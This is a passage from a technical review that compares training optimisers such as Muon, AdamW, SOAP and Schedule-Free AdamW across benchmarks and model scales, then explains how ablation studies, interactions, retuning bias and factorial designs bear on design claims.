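The two studies' results conflict directly only on MARS, because AdEMAMix is not among Wen and colleagues' eleven optimisers. The studies also used different text and different sequence lengths (4,096 tokens against 512). The published runs don't show which difference matters most, but rerunning the 720-million-weight comparison with learning rates up to 0.008 would test the tuning explanation and take only modest compute.

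### Running time across many tasks

AlgoPerf tests a broader claim because it covers tasks other than language modelling and measures running time. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report its first competition, which drew 18 entries from ten teams. On the track that allowed five trials per workload, the winner was Distributed Shampoo, a version of Shampoo that spreads its matrix computations over several processors. It cut running time by about 28 per cent on average compared with the baseline, a tuned NAdamW, which is a speedup of about 1.39 times.

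Distributed Shampoo's advantage varied widely across the eight workloads. It cut the time by more than half for a vision transformer, but by only about 7 per cent for translation and 5 per cent for one of the two speech recognisers. It was the fastest entry on only two workloads. The runner-up, Schedule-Free AdamW, was about 2 per cent slower on average, but took less than half as long as Distributed Shampoo on translation.

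Schedule-Free AdamW keeps AdamW's rescaling of each weight's update but drops the learning-rate decay, so the user does not have to choose the run length in advance. It uses a running average of the weights as the finished model, which reduces noise much as a decaying learning rate would. On the track without tuning, it was the only entry to beat the baseline, by about 8 per cent.

The 2026 results cover only the track without tuning, with 13 entries and nine workloads, including a language model for the first time. According to Kasimbeg and colleagues, Schedule-Free AdamW came first again, reaching the target on six workloads. The runner-up was an AdEMAMix entry that was in effect AdamW. It phased in AdEMAMix's extra, slower average of past gradients over 500,000 steps, but the workloads last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the extra average had little effect. The entry did well because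 its AdamW settings were good.

Another AdEMAMix entry scaled the phase-in to each workload so that the slow average took effect, and it came twelfth. On language modelling, however, it reached the target in 27 per cent of the time limit, while the baseline needed 38 per cent. This 1.4-times speedup agrees with the benchmark of Semenov and colleagues. Its settings did not do well on the other workloads, so a language-model developer and a designer of general-purpose defaults could draw opposite conclusions about AdEMAMix from this entry.

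Muon's best entry finished sixth in 2026, but that ranking depends on both the targets and the use of a single configuration for all workloads. Muon would rank first if every target were 12 per cent easier, and it led the sweeps described earlier when each workload had its own settings. Kasimbeg and colleagues also cite a comparison in which Muon was the most consistent top performer on 17 tabular datasets, and another in which Muon and SOAP reached much lower losses than AdamW on diffusion models of physical systems.

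### Short and long contexts

The length of the training sequences can also reverse a ranking. *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 optimisers on language models with 60 million to 1 billion weights, then tested the strongest on sequences of about 32,000 tokens. It reports perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The table compares models of the same design trained on short and long sequences from the same text source, C4.

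| Optimiser | Perplexity, 256-token sequences | Perplexity, 32,000-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | 13.53 | 35.40 |
| Muon | 13.72 | 22.54 |
| SOAP | 14.04 | 21.62 |
| AdamW | 14.48 | 21.87 |
| Lion | 17.02 | 23.31 |

Muon's loss was about 0.05 lower than AdamW's on short sequences and 0.03 higher on long ones. Both gaps are many times the seed-to-seed variation that other groups have measured on small models. APOLLO, which saves memory by compressing its statistics into a small random subspace, ranked first on short sequences and last by a wide margin on long ones. Li and colleagues suggest that gradients from long sequences have a more complex structure, so the compression loses more information.

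The two columns differ in more than sequence length. For the short-sequence runs, the researchers switched off weight decay and gradient clipping to isolate the update rules, and the runs did not all use the same number of tokens. Leaving out weight decay seriously hurts Muon in particular on long runs, so the first column does not compare well-tuned recipes. A further test on long sequences used both weight decay and clipping, and covered four network designs at two sizes. SOAP had the lowest perplexity in seven of the eight cases. Muon was behind AdamW at both sizes with the standard transformer, but ahead at both on one design with a form of attention that needs less compute.

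The test also measured the time and memory each optimiser used. At 1 billion weights, the optimiser's own computation took 19 milliseconds per step for AdamW, 379 for Muon and 1,372 for SOAP. SOAP's statistics took 29 gigabytes of memory, against 5 for AdamW and 2.5 for Muon, which stores only its momentum. The optimiser runs once per step whatever the batch size, so its share of the total time falls as batches grow. A delay that would cancel Muon's gain in a small run can therefore be negligible with huge batches.

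In a separate test on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, Muon reached 77.4 per cent accuracy with a vision transformer, against 72.2 for AdamW. With a residual network, their accuracy was about the same. Li and colleagues still recommend AdamW as the default reference for language models because it is stable and needs little compute, and suggest SOAP where final quality matters more than compute.

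### Muon at the scale of billions of weights

The sharpest disagreement is about the models that cost the most to train. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot AI report that Muon needs only about 52 per cent of the computation that AdamW needs for comparable performance. Wen and colleagues, extrapolating from 16 runs, predict that Muon will have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion weights and the Chinchilla amount of data. A model of that size is almost six times as large as the largest one they trained.

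Moonshot's version of Muon differs from the original in two ways, the first of which is that it adds weight decay. On a model with 800 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, Muon without decay learned faster than AdamW at first, but some of the model's weights grew too large. With decay, Muon finished ahead of both AdamW and the original Muon.

The second change adjusts the size of the update. Suppose a weight matrix has A rows and B columns. Muon's update U V^T has min(A, B) singular values, all equal to 1, so its squared entries add up to min(A, B). There are A * B entries, so the root-mean-square (RMS) size of an entry is

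```
sqrt( min(A, B) / (A * B) ) = 1 / sqrt( max(A, B) )
```

For a matrix with 4,096 columns and fewer rows, the typical size of an update's entries is 1/64, so large matrices change too slowly and small ones too fast. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply the update by sqrt(max(A, B)), the square root of the matrix's larger dimension, which makes the typical size 1 for every matrix. They then multiply by 0.2, because they found that AdamW's updates usually have an RMS size of 0.2 to 0.4 before the learning rate is applied.

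Khona and colleagues at Nvidia link the factor to momentum. If successive gradients were pure independent noise, averaging them with beta1 at 0.9 would shrink their RMS size to sqrt((1 - 0.9)/(1 + 0.9)), or about 0.23, times its original value. With these corrections, Moonshot reports that Muon can use the learning rate and weight decay chosen for AdamW without a separate search.

The main objection to the comparison is that shared settings can favour one method by accident. Lion, for instance, needs a weight decay of about 0.6, where AdamW needs 0.1. Wen and colleagues, who raise this objection, also criticise Moonshot for judging from checkpoints partway through training, and note that its scaling experiments cover only the Chinchilla amount of data. Moonshot's large model, Moonlight, trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, about 18 times the Chinchilla amount if one counts all 16 billion of its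 weights. Only 3 billion of those are active for any one token. In the small-model benchmark, SOAP had overtaken Muon at such high ratios of tokens to weights.

Moonlight shows that Muon can train a good model at this scale, but Moonshot did not train an otherwise identical model with AdamW. It compared Moonlight with published models that had used similar amounts of computation, which differ from it in data and design as well as in optimiser.

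At small scale, there is strong evidence that Muon beats AdamW on short runs. *LoopTitan* (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the weights, on 5 billion tokens. Every model trained with both optimisers had a lower loss under Muon. For one model, with three seeds per optimiser, the gap was 23.6 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, while the standard deviation between Muon's seeds was about 0.6 thousandths. *LoopTitan* also swept the learning rate for each optimiser, and the best value lay inside the range tried. At medium scale, *MuonAll* (2025) describes an earlier study of models with up to 4 billion weights, in which Muon reached target losses sooner than AdamW on the same number of devices.

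The closest thing to a direct test beyond that range comes from Nvidia, where Khona and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens with each optimiser. Both runs used batches of 25 million tokens. Muon's training loss was lower and had fewer sudden jumps.

| Benchmark score | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 73.4 | 73.7 |
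| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 54.5 | 58.2 |
| Average of coding tests | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| Average of maths tests | 79.7 | 82.5 |
| Average of common-sense tests | 81.9 | 82.4 |

Muon matched or beat AdamW on each of these measures. But each column comes from one run, and the gaps on three of the five rows are below half a point. Nvidia set Muon's learning rate by matching the size of its updates to AdamW's, without a separate sweep. If AdamW's rate was well chosen, this puts Muon at a disadvantage, which makes the result stronger evidence in its favour. The comparison includes no speedup figure, so it can't confirm Moonshot's 1.9.

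Nvidia also trained a model with 72 billion weights, 8 billion of them active. The Muon run used batches twice as large as AdamW's and increased the batch size gradually at the start, so the two runs differ in more than the optimiser. Muon averaged higher than AdamW on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on maths (80.8 against 84.0). Muon's training loss was lower, although it took about half as many steps. Taking fewer steps with larger batches is useful to a company that can spread each batch over thousands of processors, even if the total number of tokens stays the same.

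Batch size may therefore explain part of the conflict. Nvidia's batches were about fifty times larger than the half a million tokens typical of Wen and colleagues' benchmark. Raising them further made AdamW worse, while Muon and SOAP held up. Khona and colleagues suspect that AdamW's running average of squared gradients becomes a poor guide when the gradient has little noise. If Muon's advantage shrinks with model size but grows with batch size, a benchmark with moderate batches would underestimate its value to laboratories whose largest models use the largest batches. Checking this would require training models of around 7 billion weights with AdamW, NAdamW and Muon, using a learning-rate sweep for each and at least two very different batch sizes.

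### What the developers of large models compared

Many developers have adopted Muon without waiting for that experiment. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant called MuonClip, and PyTorch lists two more models trained with Muon, GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-weight GLM-5, both from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's model family, gives faster convergence and better stability as the reasons for using Muon on most of the network. Like Moonshot, DeepSeek scales Muon's updates so that it can reuse its AdamW settings.

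*Motif 3* (2026) describes another mixture-of-experts model, trained with Muon as the main optimiser throughout. Muon made the attention scores grow, which the developers controlled with the clipping technique from MuonClip. DeepSeek avoided the problem by normalising the inputs to those scores. Large models are therefore often trained with Muon plus several fixes, and a benchmark of plain Muon tests a different optimiser by Choi and colleagues' definition.

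These adoptions are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, and they are not independent of one another. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, cites anecdotal evidence from large deployments among its reasons for trying Muon. The developers then ran a pilot with 25 billion tokens per optimiser. The step-to-step volatility of the gradient norm was 0.077 with Muon and 0.191 with AdamW, and they adopted Muon because of these stability results.

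Steady gradients make a long run less likely to fail, which is reason enough for some teams to choose Muon, but they do not predict a lower loss. In Li and colleagues' long-sequence tests, Muon had the steadiest gradients overall, ranking first or second in all eight cases, but it had higher perplexity than AdamW on the standard transformer at both sizes.

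## What an ablation measures

When a recipe that combines Muon with several fixes beats AdamW, the comparison doesn't show how much each component contributed. To find out, researchers run ablations, in which they retrain the model from scratch with one component of the recipe removed or replaced.

### From brain lesions to training recipes

The word "ablation" comes from neuroscience, where researchers destroy a small part of an animal's nervous system and observe which abilities suffer. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought it to computing in a 1974 tutorial on speech-understanding systems. These programs combined hand-built modules for sounds, grammar, meaning and context, and their overall accuracy didn't show how much any one module contributed. Removing a module and measuring accuracy again gives an estimate, if the program still runs without it. If it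 doesn't, the experimenter has to replace the module with a simple substitute.

One such system, from the Stanford Research Institute, answered spoken questions about American, Soviet and British ships. Walker, Paxton and colleagues (1976), in *Speech Understanding Research*, compared each of its features with a simpler alternative and tested combinations to see whether the features affected one another. Paxton (1976), in *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, tested four design choices, such as whether to work through an utterance from left to right or outwards from a well-recognised word. The study ran all 16 combinations on 60 simulated utterances each. Checking partial phrases against the rest of the sentence clearly improved performance, while a method for keeping the program working on one interpretation did not.

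Ablation can also mean removing parts of a trained network. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 94.6 per cent accuracy, then disabled its hidden units one at a time. Disabling one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while disabling another lowered it by only 1.4. Disabling two units together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of the drops from disabling each alone.

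Removing part of a trained network measures how much the other weights have come to rely on that part. Training the network without the part from the start measures how well it can do without it, because the other weights can develop differently. The two results can differ widely. When Meyes and colleagues removed up to 80 per cent of the filters in a layer of a large image classifier, further training restored most of the lost accuracy within one round. The trained network had relied on those filters, but it could do nearly as well without them after retraining.

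### What each design estimates

Let f be the score of a trained recipe, with higher scores better, and let A be the component under study. Researchers commonly measure A's effect in four ways:

```
leave one out:   f(full recipe) - f(full recipe without A)
replacement:     f(full recipe) - f(full recipe with a simpler part instead of A)
add one in:      f(baseline + A) - f(baseline)
cumulative:      f(baseline + B + C + A) - f(baseline + B + C)
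```

Each line gives the effect of A with a particular set of other parts present. Leaving A out measures its effect when every other part of the recipe is present, and adding A alone measures its effect when no other part is. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) uses both designs to test six kinds of background information for a language model that proposes mathematical conjectures. For each of 61 theorems, the model received all six kinds, every set of five, and each kind alone, which made 13 conditions and 793 conjectures.

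The two designs can give very different results. Suppose that warm-up and gradient clipping both protect a run from erratic gradients early in training, and that either one alone is nearly enough. The final losses might be as follows (lower is better).

| | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| With warm-up | 3.30 | 3.31 |
| Without warm-up | 3.31 | 3.60 |

Both parts look almost worthless when they are removed from the full recipe one at a time, because the score falls by only 0.01, even though adding either one to the bare recipe raises the score by 0.29 and makes that part look essential. A researcher who drops both because of the leave-one-out result will lower the score by 0.30.

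Some components can't be removed, so an experimenter has to replace them. A training run must have an optimiser and a learning rate, for example, so an ablation might replace Muon with AdamW, or a cosine schedule with a constant rate. The result is the component's advantage over that particular substitute, and a weak substitute will make the advantage look larger. Krishnamachari considers replacement the most rigorous design when the component has a natural simpler counterpart.

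In a cumulative table, the researcher starts from the baseline, adds the changes one after another, and reports the gain from each. These gains always add up to the total, because each row starts where the previous one ended. But how much of the total is credited to each change usually depends on the order in which the changes were added.

### Sharding and settings in Muon

The two Muon entries in AlgoPerf's 2026 round illustrate this. The plain entry's code repeats the whole Newton-Schulz computation on every graphics processor. The sharded entry's code divides the weight matrices among the processors, starting with those that need the most computation, and the processors then exchange the finished updates. Kasimbeg and colleagues scored both versions of the code with the plain entry's settings ("old" in the table) and with the sharded entry's settings ("new").

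| | Plain code | Sharded code | Effect of sharding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old settings | 0.2969 | 0.3137 | +0.0168 |
| New settings | 0.3827 | 0.4231 | +0.0404 |
| Effect of new settings | +0.0858 | +0.1094 | |

Sharding is worth more than twice as much with the new settings as with the old ones. The difference between the two effects is the interaction. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), which describes an ablation of a recommendation system, writes it as a difference of differences:

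```
interaction = M11 - M10 - M01 + M00
            = 0.4231 - 0.3827 - 0.3137 + 0.2969
            = 0.0236
```

M11 is the score with both changes, M00 is the score with neither, and the other two are the scores with one change each. The interaction is the same whether we subtract first along the rows or first down the columns, so it is a property of the pair rather than of either change alone.

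A cumulative table assigns the whole interaction to whichever of the two is added last. If sharding is added first, it accounts for 0.0168 of the total gain of 0.1262, or 13 per cent, and the settings account for the rest. If the settings are added first, sharding accounts for 0.0404, or 32 per cent. Both tables would be correct. Averaging over the two orders splits the interaction evenly, giving 0.0286 for sharding and 0.0976 for the settings, but this is only a convention. For more than two parts, the same average over all orders is known as the Shapley value.

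The interaction probably arises because a run that misses its target earns no credit on AlgoPerf. Sharding saves the most time on models dominated by large matrices, such as the translation model. The entry with the old settings levelled off below the translation target, so extra speed could not help it there. The time saved by sharding counts only once better settings make the target reachable.

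Whether two changes interact also depends on the scale of measurement. If each change halves the training time of an eight-hour run, the first one applied saves four hours and the second saves two. The changes therefore interact when measured in hours but not when measured in ratios. The Muon interaction is present in ratios too, since sharding raises the score by 5.7 per cent with the old settings and 10.6 per cent with the new.

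Interactions are harder to measure than single effects because they are calculated from four noisy results instead of two. By the formula given earlier for comparing two methods, detecting a loss gap of 0.003 takes about 13 runs of each method when the loss has a standard deviation of 0.0027 across seeds. Detecting an interaction of that size takes about 26 runs of each of four recipes, or 104 runs in total instead of 26.

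### Removing a part without retuning the rest

Most ablations keep the full recipe's hyperparameters. Let h be the best settings for the full recipe and h' the best settings for the recipe without A. The measured loss of performance then splits into two terms:

```
f(full, h) - f(without A, h)
    =  [ f(full, h) - f(without A, h') ]          value of A with both recipes tuned
     + [ f(without A, h') - f(without A, h) ]     penalty for using the wrong settings
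```

The second term can't be negative, because h' is by definition at least as good as h for the reduced recipe. So, apart from noise, an ablation without retuning can overstate a part's value but can't understate it.

For example, lowering beta from 0.9 to 0 in SGD with momentum, without changing the learning rate, removes the averaging of gradients and, if the gradient is steady, also cuts the step length by a factor of ten. If training slows down, most of the slowdown may come from the shorter steps, which a higher learning rate would correct.

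Adding a part to a tuned baseline without retuning creates the opposite bias. The baseline runs at its best settings, but the new part runs at settings chosen without it, so the ablation understates how much the part could help. This probably happened to Shampoo and SOAP when Prime Intellect's agents tried them at learning rates chosen for other optimisers.

Some ablations are conclusive even without retuning, because the direction of the bias is known. If removing a part without retuning hardly hurts performance, the part contributes little to that recipe, since retuning could only shrink the drop. A large drop is ambiguous because retuning might recover much of it. Similarly, a part that helps when added at the baseline's own settings would help at least as much after retuning.

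The Muon scores may depend heavily on the search used to choose the settings. The plain code did much better with the other entry's settings than with its own, so the search that produced its original settings missed a large gain. Tuning the plain code further might also reduce the 0.0404 that sharding seems to add.

Retuning each recipe with 20 trials increases a leave-one-out study of ten components from 11 runs to 220. To reduce the number of runs, researchers often retune only the nuisance hyperparameters whose best values are most likely to shift, above all the learning rate.

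### Studying many components at once

A recipe with ten optional parts has 2^10 = 1,024 possible versions. Leave-one-out needs only 11 runs, one for the full recipe and one for each removal, but it can't detect interactions between parts. Several other designs need between 11 and 1,024 runs. The table assumes one run per recipe and no retuning.

| Design for ten parts | Runs | What it estimates |
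|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 11 | Effect of each part in the full recipe |
| Remove every single part and every pair | 56 | The same, plus the interaction of each pair in the full recipe |
| Fractional factorial, smaller | 32 | Average effect of each part |
| Fractional factorial, larger | 128 | Average effect of each part and each pairwise interaction |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | Everything, including interactions among many parts |

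A fractional factorial design runs a balanced subset of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a small one, for an AI agent that writes input files for a program that simulates processes such as hydraulic fracturing. The four optional parts were a search tool for the documentation, a check that stops the agent from finishing with an invalid file, the same check as a tool the agent can call at any time, and a sheet of notes. Of the 16 combinations, the researchers ran the eight with an even number of parts. Each part is then present in four of them and absent in four, and every other part is present equally often in both groups. The effect of the search tool on the agent's score is the difference between two averages:

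```
with search:     (0.885 + 0.857 + 0.893 + 0.885) / 4  =  0.880
without search:  (0.910 + 0.919 + 0.921 + 0.917) / 4  =  0.917
```

Search lowered the score by 0.037. Regrouping the same eight results gives effects between -0.008 and +0.011 for the other three parts. The standard error of each effect, estimated from the spread between repeated runs, is about 0.009, so only the harm from search is clearly larger than the noise.

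A fractional factorial design uses every run to estimate every effect, so it needs far fewer runs than leave-one-out ablation for the same precision. If the standard deviation between seeds is s, a leave-one-out effect measured with one run per recipe has a standard deviation of 1.41s. With a 32-run fractional factorial design for ten parts, it is 0.35s. Leave-one-out would need 16 runs of each of its 11 recipes, or 176 runs in total, to match that.

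The eight-run design saves runs, but it can't separate the interaction between search and the final check from the interaction between the callable check and the notes, because both change the same sums in the same way. The estimated effect of a single part also includes any interaction among the other three, which researchers usually assume is small.

A more basic difficulty is that a factorial design, unlike leave-one-out, averages its effects over recipes in which about half of the other parts are missing. Some of those recipes may be ones nobody would use, or may diverge, as a run with neither warm-up nor clipping might. A researcher who has already settled on most of the recipe learns more from removing single parts and pairs of parts from the full version.

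*CONCORD-Rec* lays out all eight combinations of the three parts most likely to interact, each with the same training budget. To avoid doubling the number of runs, it adds a fourth part only to the best combination and the most informative controls.

Factorial designs suit parts that are either present or absent. For numerical settings such as the learning rate, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, use functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA). They take the results of trials that a search has already run and fit a random forest, which is an average of many decision trees, to predict the loss of any configuration. They then split the predicted loss into a sum:

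```
loss = overall average
     + a term for each hyperparameter alone
     + a term for each pair
     + terms for larger groups
```

For example, the term for a learning rate of 0.001 is the average predicted loss at that rate over all values of the other settings, minus the overall average. Each term's importance is its share of the total variance.

In the four Muon scores, the settings account for 91 per cent of the variance, sharding for 8 per cent and the interaction between them for 1 per cent. That interaction still more than doubled the effect of sharding. The order of changes in a cumulative table can therefore matter even when their interaction accounts for little of the variance.

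Functional ANOVA needs no new runs if a random search has already covered the space, but the share of variance it assigns to each hyperparameter depends on the ranges searched. If the learning-rate range includes many values at which training diverges, the learning rate will account for nearly all the variance, even though another hyperparameter may matter more among the good configurations.

The importance index of Kasimbeg and colleagues avoids part of this problem by using only the positions of the best tenth of the trials. It is the average distance, as a fraction of the range, that the values sampled in the search would have to move to match the values in those trials. But the index also depends on where in the range the good values lie. If trials cover a range evenly and all the best ones sit at a single point, the index is 0.25 when that point is in the middle and 0.5 when it is at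 the edge. A badly centred range can therefore make a hyperparameter look more important than an equally sensitive one whose range is well centred.

### From a worse score to a recommendation

Papers often use an ablation to support a chain of claims, each of which needs its own evidence: removing the part made results worse, so the part helps, it helps for the reason given, and other people should use it.

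Luck can make a component look useful in an ablation when it isn't. The full recipe is usually the best result of a long search, so its published score tends to include a lucky seed, while each ablated version gets one fresh run. If luck added 0.0068 to that score, as in the earlier example of 100 equally good configurations, all ten components would seem to help by that much even if none did anything. Rerunning the full recipe with new seeds removes this bias. Ten separate tests at the 5 per cent level also have up to a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so Krishnamachari recommends a correction for multiple comparisons.

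An ablation must also remove the intended part. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an error in code for removing attention heads, the units through which a language model draws on earlier tokens, from the trained model GPT-2. The code set part of a layer's output to zero after the layer had already mixed the outputs of all its heads. Huang compared this with a corrected version that acts before the mixing. The effects measured with the two versions were practically uncorrelated, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

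In training research, a part can be switched on but do nothing, like the slow average in the AdEMAMix entry that was in effect AdamW. Removing the average from that entry would change nothing, but it would be wrong to conclude that the idea was useless, since the entry in which the average was active was unusually fast on language modelling.

The measure must also be able to show the damage. GPT-2 never got the right answer on one arithmetic task, so its accuracy was already zero and removing a part could not lower it. Huang instead measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which could still fall. Time to a target has the same limitation as accuracy, because runs that miss the target both with and without the part give no times to compare.

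A sound ablation can show that a part helps, but only for the recipe and workload tested. Krishnamachari notes that it doesn't establish that the part would help on another benchmark, that the components are independent, or that no other part could be removed. For example, sharding saved a lot of time on predicting advertisement clicks, where Muon's matrix work is a large part of each step, but made a negligible difference on language modelling, where computing the gradient takes most of the time.

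An ablation provides even less support for the authors' explanation. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) lists failure to identify the source of a gain among four common faults of machine-learning papers. In one of its examples, which concerns older, LSTM-type language models, researchers had credited a series of improvements to new network designs. But the gains came from better hyperparameter tuning, and a plain LSTM tuned just as carefully did better than the new designs. Ablations would have helped, though Lipton and Steinhardt warn that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

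The improved version of Schedule-Free AdamW in the 2026 AlgoPerf results shows why they are not sufficient. Some networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using statistics gathered during training. The earlier version gathered these statistics at the training weights, so they didn't fit the averaged weights used as the finished model. The new version gathers them at the averaged weights, and Kasimbeg and colleagues credit this fix with stabilising training on a residual network where it had previously failed.

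The mechanism is plausible and probably right for that network, but the new version also changed where weight decay acts and how the optimiser averages the weights. On translation, the time to the target fell from 83 to 43 per cent of the limit. Translation transformers normally have no batch normalisation, so another change must have produced that gain. On predicting molecular properties, the new version was slower, taking 37 per cent of the limit instead of 21. Separating the causes would require a run that corrects only the batch-normalisation statistics, and preferably a comparison of networks with and without batch normalisation, since the explanation predicts a gain only for networks that have it.

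Huang ranks such claims by what they establish. Showing that an intervention has an effect ranks below showing that the effect is specific to the claimed function, and showing how the part works ranks highest. The five heads that mattered most for a word-copying task easily met the first standard, since removing them hurt performance far more than removing randomly chosen heads, on examples not used to select them. The evidence that they mattered specifically for copying was weaker (p = 0.078), and weaker still in a larger repeat (p = 0.274).

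Whether to recommend a part depends on its effect, what it requires and the alternatives. Sharding needs extra code and added between 0.017 and 0.040 to Muon's score. The better settings needed no new code and added between 0.086 and 0.109, though the search for them took compute. An entrant with the plain code and the old settings would have gained more from the settings than from sharding, whichever change the table added first.

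## How large ablation studies are used to justify design choices

Most reports on a new training recipe include a table of ablations, and some studies consist almost entirely of them. How well such a table supports a design choice depends on which settings the researchers varied together, which they retuned for each variant, how many seeds they ran, and how closely the test runs resembled the planned run. The best-known studies differ widely on all of these.

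### One change at a time from a shared baseline

Raffel and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, introduced the language model T5 after a long survey of model designs, pretraining tasks, datasets and ways of adapting a pretrained model to a specific task. They started from a baseline with 220 million weights, pretrained on 34 billion tokens, and changed one aspect at a time. They warned that this might miss second-order effects, since a pretraining task might work best on a model larger than their baseline, but trying every combination would have taken too much computation.

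*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* compares many variants of a language model, and repeating every experiment would have taken too much compute. The paper reports ten training runs of the baseline, each with new starting weights and a new data order, and assumes that every variant's scores would vary by the same amount. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the baseline averaged 71.36 with a standard deviation of 0.42. Each table prints in bold every score within two standard deviations of the best. This method gives readers a measure of noise for only ten baseline runs, but it can make equally good variants look different. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation 1.41 times that of one run, so two equally good variants will land more than two of the baseline's standard deviations apart about 16 per cent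 of the time.

An ablation's result can depend heavily on the task measured. In the baseline table, removing pretraining lowered the SuperGLUE score by 18 points, but it lowered the English-to-French translation score only from 39.82 to 39.77, which is less than the noise. Pretraining mattered so little there because the translation task has so much training data of its own. An ablation measured only on that task would have made pretraining look useless.

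Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase with one training recipe, comparing them with a baseline of the same size. Many did not improve performance. The researchers considered that the changes might help only in the narrow settings where their inventors tried them, or that the gains might depend on details of the original code that other implementations don't share.

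*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeats the exercise with 20 newer changes to a Llama-style model with 1.2 billion weights. Every variant had the same text, data order and optimiser settings. Only two changes were still significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons (20 comparisons would give 0.25 per cent). One of those two failed when the researchers tested ten of the changes on a model with 3 billion weights. Its training diverged with all three seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500 and after the same build-up inside the network, so chance is an unlikely cause.

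Both studies kept the baseline's settings for every variant, which tends to make an added part look worse than it could with settings tuned for it. Their results therefore support the conclusion that adding a published change to a standard recipe without retuning will probably gain nothing. They are weaker evidence that the changes are worthless, since some might have helped with a different learning rate.

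### Separating a method from the code around it

Implementation details can affect results more than the method credited for them. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed this for two popular reinforcement learning methods, TRPO and PPO. Both train a policy, the network that chooses actions, in small steps, because experience gathered under one policy is a poor guide to a very different one. TRPO directly limits the average change in action probabilities. PPO clips the training objective so that raising an action's probability no longer improves the objective once the ratio of new to old probability passes a limit. Researchers widely credited PPO's better results to this clipping.

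The standard PPO code also contained nine other features that the original paper mentioned only in passing or not at all, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. Most of them would work with TRPO too. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents with all 16 combinations of four of these features on two simulated robots, using five seeds and a new learning-rate search for each combination. Three of the four (reward scaling, the learning-rate schedule and the method for setting initial weights) were necessary for the highest rewards.

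They then tested each method with and without the code features. Each figure in the table is the average reward of at least 80 agents, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±6 per cent or less.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with code features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without code features | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with code features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

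PPO with its usual code features beat plain TRPO by 501, 470 and 220 points on the three tasks. Without those features, its lead was -56, 99 and 88 points, so they account for most of the advantage. Their share depends on the order of the steps, as in any cumulative table. On Walker2d, the features account for the whole lead if they are added after the switch from TRPO to PPO, but for 259 of the 501 points if they are added before it. The features helped on every task under either order, while the effect of switching from TRPO to PPO changed sign with the order on two of the three.

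The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Engstrom and colleagues chose TRPO's code features by grid search but took PPO's from the standard code, and they gave TRPO an extra schedule. These differences may explain part of TRPO's win on Humanoid.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* reports that PPO without clipping, but with a tuned set of code features, earned rewards of 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. The paper describes the difference from ordinary PPO as small, which fits Humanoid but not Walker2d, where ordinary PPO scored 425 points more and the confidence intervals don't overlap. It has stronger evidence against the usual explanation that clipping keeps the ratio of new to old action probabilities within a limit. At the start of each update the two policies are the same, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step, which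 can push ratios past the limit. In the paper's measurements, the largest ratios regularly exceeded it.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, extended this work to more than 50 such choices, implemented in a single codebase, and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks. They argue that papers rarely discuss these choices, so published descriptions differ from the code and it is hard to tell where progress came from. The agents covered only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, because 50 on-off choices have about 10^15 combinations. The study can therefore support advice about which choices usually matter on tasks like these five, but it can't identify the best overall combination.

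### Taking Muon apart

Language-model researchers can do far fewer runs, so their ablations usually follow a single sequence of changes from the old recipe to the new one. Li and colleagues, whose comparison of 24 optimisers was discussed earlier, did this for Muon on a transformer with 350 million weights and short training sequences. They began with AdamW, removed its division by the square root of v, and then added Muon's parts one by one. The last column gives their perplexities converted to losses.

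| Recipe | Perplexity | Change in loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 17.78 | |
| Without the division | 70.74 | +1.381 |
| Plus Newton-Schulz orthogonalisation | 16.86 | -1.434 |
| Plus learning-rate scaling for each matrix | 16.76 | -0.006 |
| Plus Nesterov momentum (full Muon) | 16.60 | -0.010 |

Nesterov momentum gives the current gradient extra weight, as in NAdamW. Li and colleagues conclude that orthogonalisation, which makes all the singular values roughly equal, is the core of Muon and that the other two parts are refinements.

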